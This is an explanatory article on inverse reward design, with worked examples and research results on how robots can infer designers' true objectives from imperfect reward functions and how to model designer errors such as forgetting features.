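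A longer reward function would help Alice, but probably not enough. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which a system that optimises any fixed, incomplete account of someone's preferences will make that person arbitrarily worse off. Even careful designers would therefore benefit from a method that accounts for what they left out.

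### The designer model

The method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the training environment they have in mind. Three steps turn this assumption into a probability:

1. Take a reward function the designer could have written, and work out how the robot would behave under it in the training environment.
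2. Score that behaviour by the true reward.
3. Let the chance of writing that reward function rise exponentially with the score.

In symbols,

P(written | true) = exp(β × V(written, true)) ÷ Z(true)

V(written, true) is the average true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. Each reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass, so V is the robot's total for each feature multiplied by its true weight. Z adds up the same exponential for every reward function w that the designer could have written:

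Z(true) = Σ exp(β × V(w, true))

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(true | written) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × V(written, true)) ÷ Z(true)

The numbers a designer writes affect the result only through the behaviour they produce. In the courtyard, flower penalties of 3 and 30 both send the robot down the paved path, so they count as the same evidence even if the designer chose 30 for emphasis.

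Z is the hard part to compute, because it requires calculating the robot's behaviour under every reward function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of reward functions instead of all of them. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from demonstrations. It calculates how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations. β is larger when the designer is more reliable.

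### Lava, which never appeared in training

Suppose Alice's robot can reach its target along a dirt path or take a shortcut across one square of lava, and the shortcut saves 2 points. The true weight on lava might be −10, 0 or +10, with equal prior probability. In an environment without lava, the weight doesn't affect the true value of anything the robot could do, so V and Z are the same for all three weights. After the inference, each weight still has a probability of one third.

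Despite this uncertainty, a robot that maximises its average reward takes the shortcut to save 2 points, because the three weights average 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot cautious. It draws a set of reward functions from the inferred distribution and picks the route whose worst score across the set is highest. At worst, the shortcut scores 8 points less than the path, so the robot takes the path.

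Cautious planning also needs a fixed point of comparison. Adding the same number of points to every route does not change which route is best, so that number cannot be inferred, and each sampled reward function includes an arbitrary amount. The table shows how this can mislead the robot.

| Sampled reward function | Dirt path | Lava shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is −10, with 50 added to every route | 50 | 42 |
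| Lava is +10, with nothing added | 0 | 12 |
| Worst score | 0 | 12 |

The shortcut now has the better worst score, and the robot drives into the lava. On the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Hadfield-Menell recalled that cautious planning "totally failed" at first for this reason, and that finding the cause took a long time. The remedy is to choose a reference behaviour and give it the same score under every sampled reward function. If the path scores 0 under both, the shortcut's worst score is −8 again.

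The reference behaviour also becomes what the robot falls back on when it is unsure. A very uncertain robot stays where it is if the reference is its starting position, and tries to do what it did in training if the reference is its average behaviour there. The designer has to choose the reference, because the inference does not determine it.

Filan worried that a robot that interprets its instructions would be hard to predict. He compared Emacs, a text editor that shows exactly what you type, with Google, which guesses what you meant. Hadfield-Menell replied that for complex tasks, predictable behaviour is often predictably bad. The fallback at least lets designers decide one piece of behaviour in advance.

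### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. A second version imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A written reward that relied on the first sensor would send the robot into the lava, but the training maps gave no reason for preferring either sensor. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

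In two harder versions, no feature marked lava. Instead, each square had 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the written reward used those numbers directly, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. When a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, all the robots did worse. A robot that took the written reward literally was fairly likely to face at least one lava square that the classifier had labelled as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the original 50 numbers.

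Overall, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, but no human designers took part. A computer picked the written rewards at random in the two simple versions, and the researchers set them in the harder ones at 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiments show that the inference can protect a robot from a missing lava penalty, but not that people choose rewards the way the model assumes.

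The test also favoured caution. The only new terrain was harmful, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They had compared several forms of cautious planning on the two simple versions and kept the best, which probably inflates the results a little.

### Mud, which did appear in training

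Now suppose the training environment has a patch of mud on the direct route. Crossing it costs Alice 2 points if she minds mud and nothing if she does not. A detour costs 1 point either way. Alice could write a reward function that penalises mud, which would make the robot take the detour, or one that ignores mud, which would make it cross. She writes the one that ignores mud. With β = 5, the designer model gives

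P(ignores mud | minds mud) = e⁻¹⁰ ÷ (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.007

P(ignores mud | doesn't mind) = e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993

If Alice was equally likely beforehand to mind mud or not, the probability that she doesn't mind it is now 0.993 ÷ (0.993 + 0.007), or about 99 percent.

The denominators here are the two values of Z. Without them, the odds that mud is harmless would be e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. Dividing by Z lowers them to e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1, because a designer who minds mud loses 1 point even if the robot takes the detour. Crossing leaves her only 1 point worse off than the detour would.

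The calculation is correct if Alice thought about mud. But people leave out about half of what matters to them, so she may have forgotten it. The designer model doesn't account for forgetting, so it treats a missing mud penalty from someone who minds mud as an unlikely slip.

Planning for the worst case does not reliably help either. If the robot draws 50 reward functions from the inferred distribution, there is only about a 29 percent chance that any of them penalises mud. If none does, even the cautious plan goes straight across the mud.

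Lowering β reduces confidence in every inference from what Alice wrote, including those from penalties she chose deliberately. With β = 1, the probability that mud is harmless falls to 73 percent, but if she had deliberately penalised mud, the probability that she minded it would also be only 73 percent. A better repair is to include a chance of forgetting in the designer model.

The robot would be safer if the mud had been in a corner where the robot had no reason to go. Both reward functions would then have produced the same behaviour, the odds between them would have stayed even, and a cautious robot would avoid mud later. So the inference leaves the robot unsure about features that could not have affected its behaviour in training, but overconfident about overlooked features that did.

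### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

One way to reduce the remaining uncertainty is to ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is training an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She penalises price, sees the assistant pick a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The assistant then correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one.

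Basic inverse reward design learns only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, which doesn't reveal how she feels about flying overnight. With the active method, she chooses between two reward functions that would both pick a worse flight, either a $6 overnight one or an $8 daytime one. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. Comparing inferior options reveals much more than finding the best one. Five reward functions allow only 5 possible choices of the best but 120 possible rankings.

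At each step, the method selects the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the true reward. The designer can be asked to choose from a short list of reward functions, or to set a few weights while the rest stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and on navigating a small grid with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen short lists led to better choices in new environments than the basic method. Selecting the questions carefully improved the results further.

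These designers were also simulated. Their answers followed the same designer model that the method used to interpret them, with the same β of 0.5, so the experiments show how well the questions work when that model is correct. Mindermann and colleagues suspect that real people choose more accurately from a short list than from a long one, but did not test this.

Questions might help with forgotten features in a way the simulation could not show, because people recognise many objectives that they fail to list. If Alice saw one robot cross the mud and another go around it, she might remember that she minds robots crossing it. But a method that starts from her finished reward function may never ask. If it is already 99 percent sure that mud is harmless, a question about mud can yield at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the odds are even, so it would ask about almost anything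 else first. Mindermann and colleagues avoid this by starting the questions before the designer has written anything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead aim questions at features that a person seems to have taught poorly.

The active method also cannot learn how the designer feels about lava if no training environment contains any. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to batches of environments that the robot encounters during use. The designer answers the same question for each environment in a batch, and the robot plans cautiously in the meantime.

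### Designing for one environment at a time

Designers usually have to find one reward function that works everywhere, and fixing it for one environment can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward function for each environment. The method then looks for a true reward that would explain all of them:

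P(true | written₁, …, writtenₙ) ∝ P(true) × P(written₁ | true) × … × P(writtenₙ | true)

Each factor applies the designer model from basic inverse reward design to one environment. The robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution, so this version is not cautious.

Ratner and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first study, 30 people set reward weights with sliders for five grid maps. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Every participant used both design methods. The researchers measured time, ease of use and regret, which is how much less true reward the robot gets in unseen environments than it would with the best possible behaviour.

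On average across the two studies, designing for one environment at a time

- took 51.4 percent less time;
- led to 69.8 percent less regret;
- scored 84.6 percent higher for ease of use.

Designing rewards separately for each environment might have worked better only because the method interpreted those rewards instead of taking them literally. To check this, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward functions that people had written for all the environments together. In the grid study, this reduced regret, but designing separately still did better. So inference and separate design both seem to help, and the reduction in regret is some evidence that the inference works on rewards written by people.

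Three further studies on grid maps, with 80 people each, tested when it helps to design a reward function separately for each map. Separate design had the clearest advantage when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. When maps contained all five, people again had to consider every terrain type at once, and when they contained only two, either approach was easy. Separate design saved time with five maps but not clearly with three, seven or nine, although it still reduced regret. Maps on which few reward functions worked were harder for people but gave the method more information.

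However, participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and had a slider for each relevant feature. They could misjudge a weight, but they were unlikely to forget a feature or be unsure what good behaviour looked like. Ratner and colleagues say they showed everyone the route so that differences in taste would not affect the results. The studies are good evidence that separate design makes weights easier to set, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents omissions.

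Separate design can even make an omission worse. The formula treats each reward function as an independent piece of evidence, but someone who forgets mud in one environment will probably forget it in the next. If Alice ignores mud in three environments like the one above, the odds that mud is harmless rise from 148:1 to about 3,300,000:1 (e¹⁵:1).

Multiplying evidence also causes problems when the sources conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue that if two inferred rewards disagree because a designer model is wrong, the method should fall back on a broader range of possible rewards. Their algorithm balanced caution and usefulness well in a toy environment.

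### Finding environments that expose a bad reward

Designers also need to know which environments to test, since a reward function that works in easy ones can fail in hard ones, as it did for many of the experts in Hungry Thirsty. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose the next environment. The designer writes a reward function, and the robot infers what the true reward might be, then looks for an environment where the designer's next reward function should be most informative. The current reward tends to lead to bad behaviour in these environments.

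He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane around two other cars and two traffic cones. In each round, the program considered 64 layouts drawn from a set of about 274,000. With simulated designers, the layouts it chose led to better driving than random layouts or the hardest-looking ones, which had the most obstacles nearby. In one revealing layout, the robot crashed on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

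The study also had 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution write reward functions over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or driving too fast. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the program had chosen the layouts by expected information.

Searching directly for layouts in which the car breaks one of the seven rules would miss faults that nobody wrote a rule for, according to He and Dragan. In some of the layouts that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke no rule, and in several of these it narrowly avoided a crash.

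The program can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so it would never have shown Alice lava unless someone had already thought to include it. It also has the same problem with mud, because once the inference assigns a probability near 1 to mud being harmless, the program no longer rates a muddy environment as informative.

Suppose Alice comes across the mud anyway and adds a penalty for it. To allow for new features, He and Dragan's method goes back over her earlier reward functions and recalculates what they imply. But her first reward function sent the robot through mud, and the calculation still treats that as evidence that she didn't mind. If she wrote each reward function for its own environment and both patches of mud have the costs given above, the first gives odds of 148 to 1 that mud is harmless, and the second is equally strong evidence that it isn't. The two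 cancel, so the method returns to even odds even though Alice has just corrected her mistake.

### What the model assumes about designers

The basic model makes three assumptions about designers, and each leads to a particular misreading when it fails.

| Assumption | A designer who breaks it | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| The designer foresees the behaviour the reward will produce in training | P23, whose reward in Hungry Thirsty made the agent stay at the water in the hardest layout | P23 prefers an agent that stands at the water, hungry |
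| The designer considers every feature present | Alice, who forgot the mud | Alice doesn't mind mud |
| The designer errs only at random, and makes costly mistakes less often | The ten designers who all set the flower penalty 2 too low | They care little about flowers |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the third assumption as a limitation. They describe their error model as relatively simple and leave systematic errors and studies of real designers to future work. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the robot can measure. If the robot could measure only the colour of terrain, probably no set of weights would capture what Alice wants.

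The method also depends on knowing which environments the designer had in mind. P23's reward was valid in the easy layouts. If the method counts only those as training environments, it will interpret the reward correctly and still allow for other explanations in the harder ones. If it also counts the hardest layout, which P23 may never have pictured, it will treat the same four numbers as evidence that P23 wants the agent to stay hungry.

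## How can known human errors be built into the inference?

Basic inverse reward design infers the wrong objective from Alice's written reward because its model of the designer doesn't include forgetting. Adding the error to P(written | true) lets the method account for it. Most of the errors in the earlier sections are easy to add in theory, but researchers have built and tested only some of these changes, mostly on demonstrations or choices rather than written rewards.

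### Forgetting

Let f be the chance that the designer forgets a feature and so gives it no weight. The designer model becomes

P(written | true) = f × P(written | forgot) + (1 − f) × P(written | remembered)

The "remembered" term is the original designer model. For Alice's mud, take f = 0.5. That is close to the share of objectives that students left out, but nobody has measured it for designers, so the number is only illustrative. If Alice forgets mud, she writes the reward function that ignores it, whether or not she minds mud. With β = 5 as before,

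P(ignores mud | minds mud) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.007 ≈ 0.503

P(ignores mud | doesn't mind) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.993 ≈ 0.997

If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that mud is harmless is now 0.997 ÷ (0.997 + 0.503), or 66 percent, compared with 99 percent without accounting for forgetting.

Unlike a lower β, the forgetting term does not weaken the evidence from penalties Alice chose deliberately. If she had penalised mud, she must have remembered it, and the method would still give a 99 percent probability that she minds it.

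A robot that maximises its average reward would still cross the mud, because a 34 percent chance of losing 2 points is an expected loss of 0.68 points, less than the 1 point lost by taking the detour. The new term matters when a robot plans cautiously or asks questions. Among 50 reward functions drawn from the new distribution, at least one will almost certainly penalise mud, compared with a 29 percent chance under the old one. A question about mud can now yield about 0.9 bits of information, so a robot that picks the most informative question might well ask it.

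Modelling forgetting also lets Alice correct herself. When she ignored mud in one environment and penalised it in the next, the basic model returned to even odds. With f = 0.5, ignoring mud is evidence of only 2 to 1 that she doesn't mind it, while penalising it is still evidence of 148 to 1 that she does. Together they favour her minding it by about 75 to 1.

Someone who forgets mud once will probably forget it again, so the method should not treat repeated silence about it as new evidence. Suppose Alice ignores mud in three environments. If the method assumes that she forgets independently each time, the estimated probability that mud is harmless rises to 89 percent. If it assumes that she either has mud in mind throughout or never thinks of it, the estimate stays at 66 percent. People are also less likely to forget what matters most to them, so silence is stronger evidence against a large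 concern than against a small one. With a forgetting probability of f = 0.1, for example, the probability that mud is harmless is 90 percent.

The lava experiments of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not need a term for forgotten features, because the training maps contained no lava. Nobody appears to have tested such a term on reward functions that people wrote for environments containing the forgotten feature.

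### Uneven attention

Forgetting treats attention as all or nothing. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, let it vary by giving each feature its own beta. They study demonstrations, in which a person guides a robot arm through a task. The probability of a movement τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

where φᵢ(τ) is the amount of feature i in the movement, such as distance from a laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably they attend to it. Beta and theta appear only as a product. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop (θ near 0) or may have been busy keeping the cup upright (β near 0), and the demonstrations look the same.

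The method looks for features whose values vary a lot across demonstrations, compared with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task, such as distance from an apple. The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. It gives that feature a low beta in the old demonstrations and a high beta in the new ones.

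Twelve people tried this on a real robot. When the robot named the neglected feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or just showed what it had learned (−0.016). The effect is small, and most of it came from the designer model. When the researchers used the demonstrations from the first case but ignored the difference in attention, the reward got worse by 0.017. People also became less consistent about the features the robot had not named, as expected if attention is limited.

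In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues replace the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. For the neglected features, it discards what it learned and starts from a flat prior, which treats every weight as equally plausible. This concentrates its uncertainty on those features, so the usual rule of asking the most informative question selects questions about them.

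In simulation, this method beat the standard one by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in one combination. The researchers also ran the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the simulated demonstrator had neglected the cat, the arm carried the knife much closer to the cat under the standard method than under this one, even after ten questions.

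The method has two weaknesses in simulation. If it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards useful information. Telling people to look only at the neglected feature helped at first but could hurt later, because their answers then gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

Another 12 people took part in the user study. The flat prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and worked best together. But a simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed teaching, and the robot was told which feature the demonstrator had neglected. The participants had read a list of all four aims and only chose between movements. The study therefore shows that people can fill a known gap by answering questions, but it does not show that the robot can find gaps that people leave.

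Neither paper deals with written rewards, and the test for neglect does not carry over directly, because someone who forgets mud consistently gives it a weight of zero. A method would have to measure the robot's behaviour instead, and check whether its time in the mud varies from map to map with what lies on its route. That variation would flag mud as a feature to ask about, though it could not show whether Alice forgot it or doesn't care.

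### Doubting particular judgements

Beta can also vary from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to the choices between pairs of answers that developers use to train language models. A second model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a known bias, such as anchoring on the first number someone sees. The beta for that choice is

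β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which trust starts to fall and k is how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for instance, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a beta of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

In the experiment, simulated people preferred the biased answer three times out of four, across 29 biases. A model trained on these choices with a fixed beta gave the unbiased answer about 1.7 percent of the time, whether beta was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. A model trained with the adjusted beta gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for a model with no such training. This is strong evidence that a single beta, however low, cannot handle a systematic error.

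The method discards suspect evidence rather than correcting it, so it needs some sound evidence. Here a quarter of the choices were sound. If all ten designers set the flower penalty 2 too low, ignoring them would leave the robot with its prior assumption, whereas a model of the shortfall would recover the correct penalty of 3. The judge must also recognise the bias. For the 21 biases it identified more than 85 percent of the time, the improvement exceeded 80 percentage points, but for the four on which it scored below 55 percent, the improvement was at most 1 point. A judge that reads a reward function could flag a lopsided weight in the same way, but it would be harder for it to detect something missing.

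### Wrong expectations

A designer who remembers everything can still write a bad reward because they misunderstand the agent or its world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) base their theory in *Expectation Alignment* on this error. In the theory, people start from expectations about behaviour, such as "reach the door" and "never enter the flower bed", and write a reward that would meet them in the world as they picture it. The reward is misspecified if any behaviour that is optimal under it in the real world breaks an expectation.

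Mechergui and Sreedharan's simplest example has three states. The agent starts in one and can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which switch leads there. If they think it is the left-hand switch, they reward pressing it, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. A reward for pressing the right-hand switch would work, but the supervisor would reject it as a mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward that is correct both under the supervisor's beliefs and in reality, and that this rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one.

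The example depends on what the designer can reward. In its formal version, the supervisor can reward only actions, and the agent cannot act in an end state, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work however the switches were wired. The impossibility holds for designers who can reward only actions, and it is a good argument for rewarding outcomes where possible.

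Inverse reward design can accommodate a mistaken picture if the method considers several pictures m that the designer might have had:

P(written | true) = Σ P(m) × exp(β × Vₘ(written, true)) ÷ Zₘ(true)

Vₘ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward would produce in world m, and Zₘ is the matching total. This formula is an illustration, not a published model. Suppose a supervisor who wants safety values the safe state at 1 and the unsafe state at 0, while one who wants harm values them the other way round. Suppose also that β = 5 and the prior probability that the supervisor wants safety is 99 percent. If the method assumes that the supervisor knows the wiring, a reward for the left switch lowers that probability to 40 percent. If it allows a 20 percent chance that the supervisor has the switches reversed, the same reward lowers the probability only to 96 percent.

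Mechergui and Sreedharan's own algorithm works with expectations instead of probabilities. It assumes that the designer's picture is known and that the designer has only two kinds of expectation, states to reach and states to avoid. It then takes these steps:

1. Find all the behaviours that are optimal under the written reward in the designer's picture.
2. List the states that every one of them visits, as possible goals, and the states that none of them visits, as possibly forbidden.
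3. Look for a plan in the real world that reaches all the possible goals and avoids everything possibly forbidden.
4. If there is none, ask the designer about the states that get in the way, and try again.

They tested it on five kinds of grid world, from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 squares, in which the simulated designer was wrong about something, such as the position of an obstacle or the existence of a moving walkway. It needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. If the designer's answers are right, it either finds a plan that meets every expectation or reports that none exists.

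A version of inverse reward design broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average in the same grids. But this version skipped the inference and could not ask questions. It rewarded every possible goal and penalised every possibly forbidden state. The comparison is good evidence for asking questions, but little evidence of how the full method would have performed.

The algorithm does not solve the mud problem either. If Alice's reward sends the robot through a muddy square in her own picture, the algorithm removes that square from the list of squares that might be forbidden. An extension for designers who choose imperfectly would put the square back on the list if some nearly optimal route avoids it, but the researchers did not test it.

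*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to wants that seem too obvious to state. A tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may be looking forward to crossing the river but not mention it, because every route they know crosses it. A guide who knows about the metro could take them under the river instead. For each picture of the world a user might have, the method lists the states they would think unavoidable, and it asks about those the robot cannot easily include. On 8 × 8 grids it needed 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every candidate took 11.6 in three of the four environments. These users were simulated too, and the method covers only wants that the user thought would be met anyway.

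Both methods require a rough idea of what the designer believes. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes an algorithm that learns a user's mistaken beliefs about how a system responds, then uses them to recover accurate rewards from the user's misguided demonstrations, which standard inference could not do.

### Narrow options

A person can only choose from the options they consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two bags will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

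In the designer model, the options are the reward functions that Z sums over, and Mindermann and colleagues explicitly assume that the method is given these options. A model of a narrower search would include in Z only the reward functions that the designer considered, such as the few that each participant in Hungry Thirsty tried.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Simulated people demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, choosing the best route from a limited set, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right set. Negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

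| Who had the best option | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both | Includes all the person's options and more | −0.04 |
| Both | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Includes all the person's options and more | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

The result in the last row is so bad because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, a person with only two poor routes picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other route and included several shorter routes with less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible.

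This happens less often than the average suggests. The median regret was zero in every row, and one of the 24 cases accounts for half of the 2.059. The sets were also random, apart from one example in which the person considered only routes that end at the goal. In that example, the person had to demonstrate a long route through lava, and the regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the last row less likely. This would not help with mud, because the method already assumed, wrongly, that Alice had considered a mud penalty. The forgetting model can be read as uncertainty about her options. Half the time she chooses between penalising mud and ignoring it, and half the time she sees only the option of ignoring it. A designer's saved drafts would be direct evidence of which options they considered, and drafts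 are easy to keep.

### Numbers that only rank states

No published designer model for written rewards seems to describe people who choose numbers only to match a ranking of states, as most participants in Hungry Thirsty did. A simple construction is to assume that, with probability q, the designer's numbers express only an order:

P(written | true) = q × P(written | ranks states) + (1 − q) × P(written | foresees behaviour)

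Under the "ranks states" term, every set of numbers in the right order is equally likely, whatever behaviour it produces.

Take P23, whose 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty kept the agent at the water in the hardest layout, where 0 would have made it fetch food. Either number fits the ranking. Suppose a designer who foresees the behaviour picks the number that suits them 99 percent of the time. The basic model then gives a 99 percent probability that P23 wants the agent to stand at the water, if that was as likely beforehand as wanting it to eat. With q = 0.8,

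P(0.5 | wants water) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.598

P(0.5 | wants food) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402

and the probability falls to 60 percent. Almost any other information about what P23 wants, such as the sentence describing the task, would now outweigh the number.

Researchers have modelled related errors in people's behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) models short-sighted demonstrators with too low a discount factor. A designer who never adds up rewards resembles the extreme case, γ = 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* covers the similar case of people who choose between clips by the quality of each action. The closest test with real people is the dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues, though its participants commented on actions rather than ranking states.

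### Weights meant for another range

The designer who gave speed and correctness 0.5 each was thinking of waits of up to a minute, but the scoring code applied the weight to a range of 2 seconds. A designer model can treat the range R that the designer had in mind as unknown:

P(written | true) = Σ P(R) × P(written | true, R)

This example is also invented. Suppose the response-time rubric has a weight of 0.5. If the designer was thinking of the actual range of 2 seconds, each second is worth half as much as a correct answer. If they were thinking of their usual range of 60 seconds, each second is worth a sixtieth as much. Suppose also that designers think of their usual range 70 percent of the time, and that both values were equally plausible beforehand. The method then assigns a probability of 70 percent to a sixtieth and 30 percent to a half, whereas a literal reading assigns 100 percent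 to a half.

The experiments on attribute ranges could supply starting values for P(R), since they measured how far people adjust. Those values should depend on how the designer was asked for the weight. Asking the designer for the longest and shortest waits they had pictured would be more useful than any of these averages, because the answer reveals R directly.

### Memorable cases

Finally, a designer may write a reward that suits the cases they remember. Separate rewards for each environment, as in the method of Ratner and colleagues, keep one case from crowding out the others. When one reward has to serve every case, a possible construction is

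P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × Σ pᵢ × sᵢ × Vᵢ(written, true))

where pᵢ is how often case i occurs, Vᵢ is the true value of the resulting behaviour in that case, and sᵢ is how much its memorability inflates it. With every s equal to 1, the designer weighs cases by how common they are. Lieder and colleagues' theory suggests that s should grow with how extreme the outcome is.

The designer who had just pulled the robot out of the pond wrote a penalty of 3 points for taking the path. Accidents happen on one trip in a thousand, so a method with s = 1 infers an accident penalty of 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points. With s = 10, it infers 3 ÷ (0.001 × 10) = 300, the correct value. At a bridge where the robot falls in on one trip in 500, the robot would take a detour with a penalty of up to 6 points under the first method, while the designer would want it to accept no more than 0.6.

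Because s and the cost of an accident appear only as a product, like beta and theta in the attention model, they can't be estimated separately from the penalty alone. A penalty of 3 fits both a designer shaken by a recent accident and a calm one who thinks accidents are ten times worse. The date of the change would help, since a penalty that appears the morning after an accident and shrinks over the following months suggests that the designer was reacting to a fresh memory.

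### The errors compared

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for some biases, an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish a biased user from an unbiased user in a different world, although deliberately changing the rewards sometimes makes it possible to tell them apart. The last column of the table therefore mostly lists things to ask the designer or to record while they work.

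| Error | Change to the designer model | Existing test | Data needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a feature | A chance f that the feature gets no weight | None on written rewards | The designer's reaction when someone names the feature |
| Uneven attention | A separate beta for each feature | Simulations and two 12-person studies by Merker and colleagues, on demonstrations and choices | Several demonstrations, then questions about the features that vary |
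| Biased single judgements | A lower beta for suspect judgements | Horter and colleagues, on simulated choices | A judge that recognises the bias, and some unbiased judgements |
| Wrong expectations | Behaviour predicted in the world as the designer pictures it | Mechergui and Sreedharan, on written rewards from simulated designers | What the designer expects the system to do |
| Wants thought inevitable | States that seem unavoidable to the designer become possible goals | Tulli and colleagues, on simulated users | The routes the designer knows about, and answers about specific states |
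| Narrow options | Z covers only the options considered | Freedman and colleagues, on simulated demonstrations | Saved drafts and the alternatives the designer rejected |
| Numbers that only rank states | A chance q that only the order counts | None on written rewards | The designer's ranking of whole behaviours |
| Weights blind to range | An unknown range R behind each weight | None | The best and worst levels the designer pictured, or one trade-off question |
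| Overweighted memorable cases | Each case's frequency multiplied by its memorability s | None | Dated changes to the objective, a log of incidents and the true frequencies |

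## Can a method learn these errors, and what if it models them wrongly?

The forgetting model needs a value for f, the chance that a designer overlooks a feature, but f cannot be estimated from her reward functions alone. Suppose a designer writes rewards for worlds with 20 features and gives a weight to 8 of them. If a share m of the features matters to her, and she forgets each of those with probability f, she will weight a share m(1 − f). Here that share is 0.4, which fits m = 0.4 with no forgetting, m = 0.8 with f = 0.5, and m = 1 with f = 0.6. More reward functions would improve the estimate of m(1 − f) but would not determine m and f separately.

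### Wants and errors that explain each other

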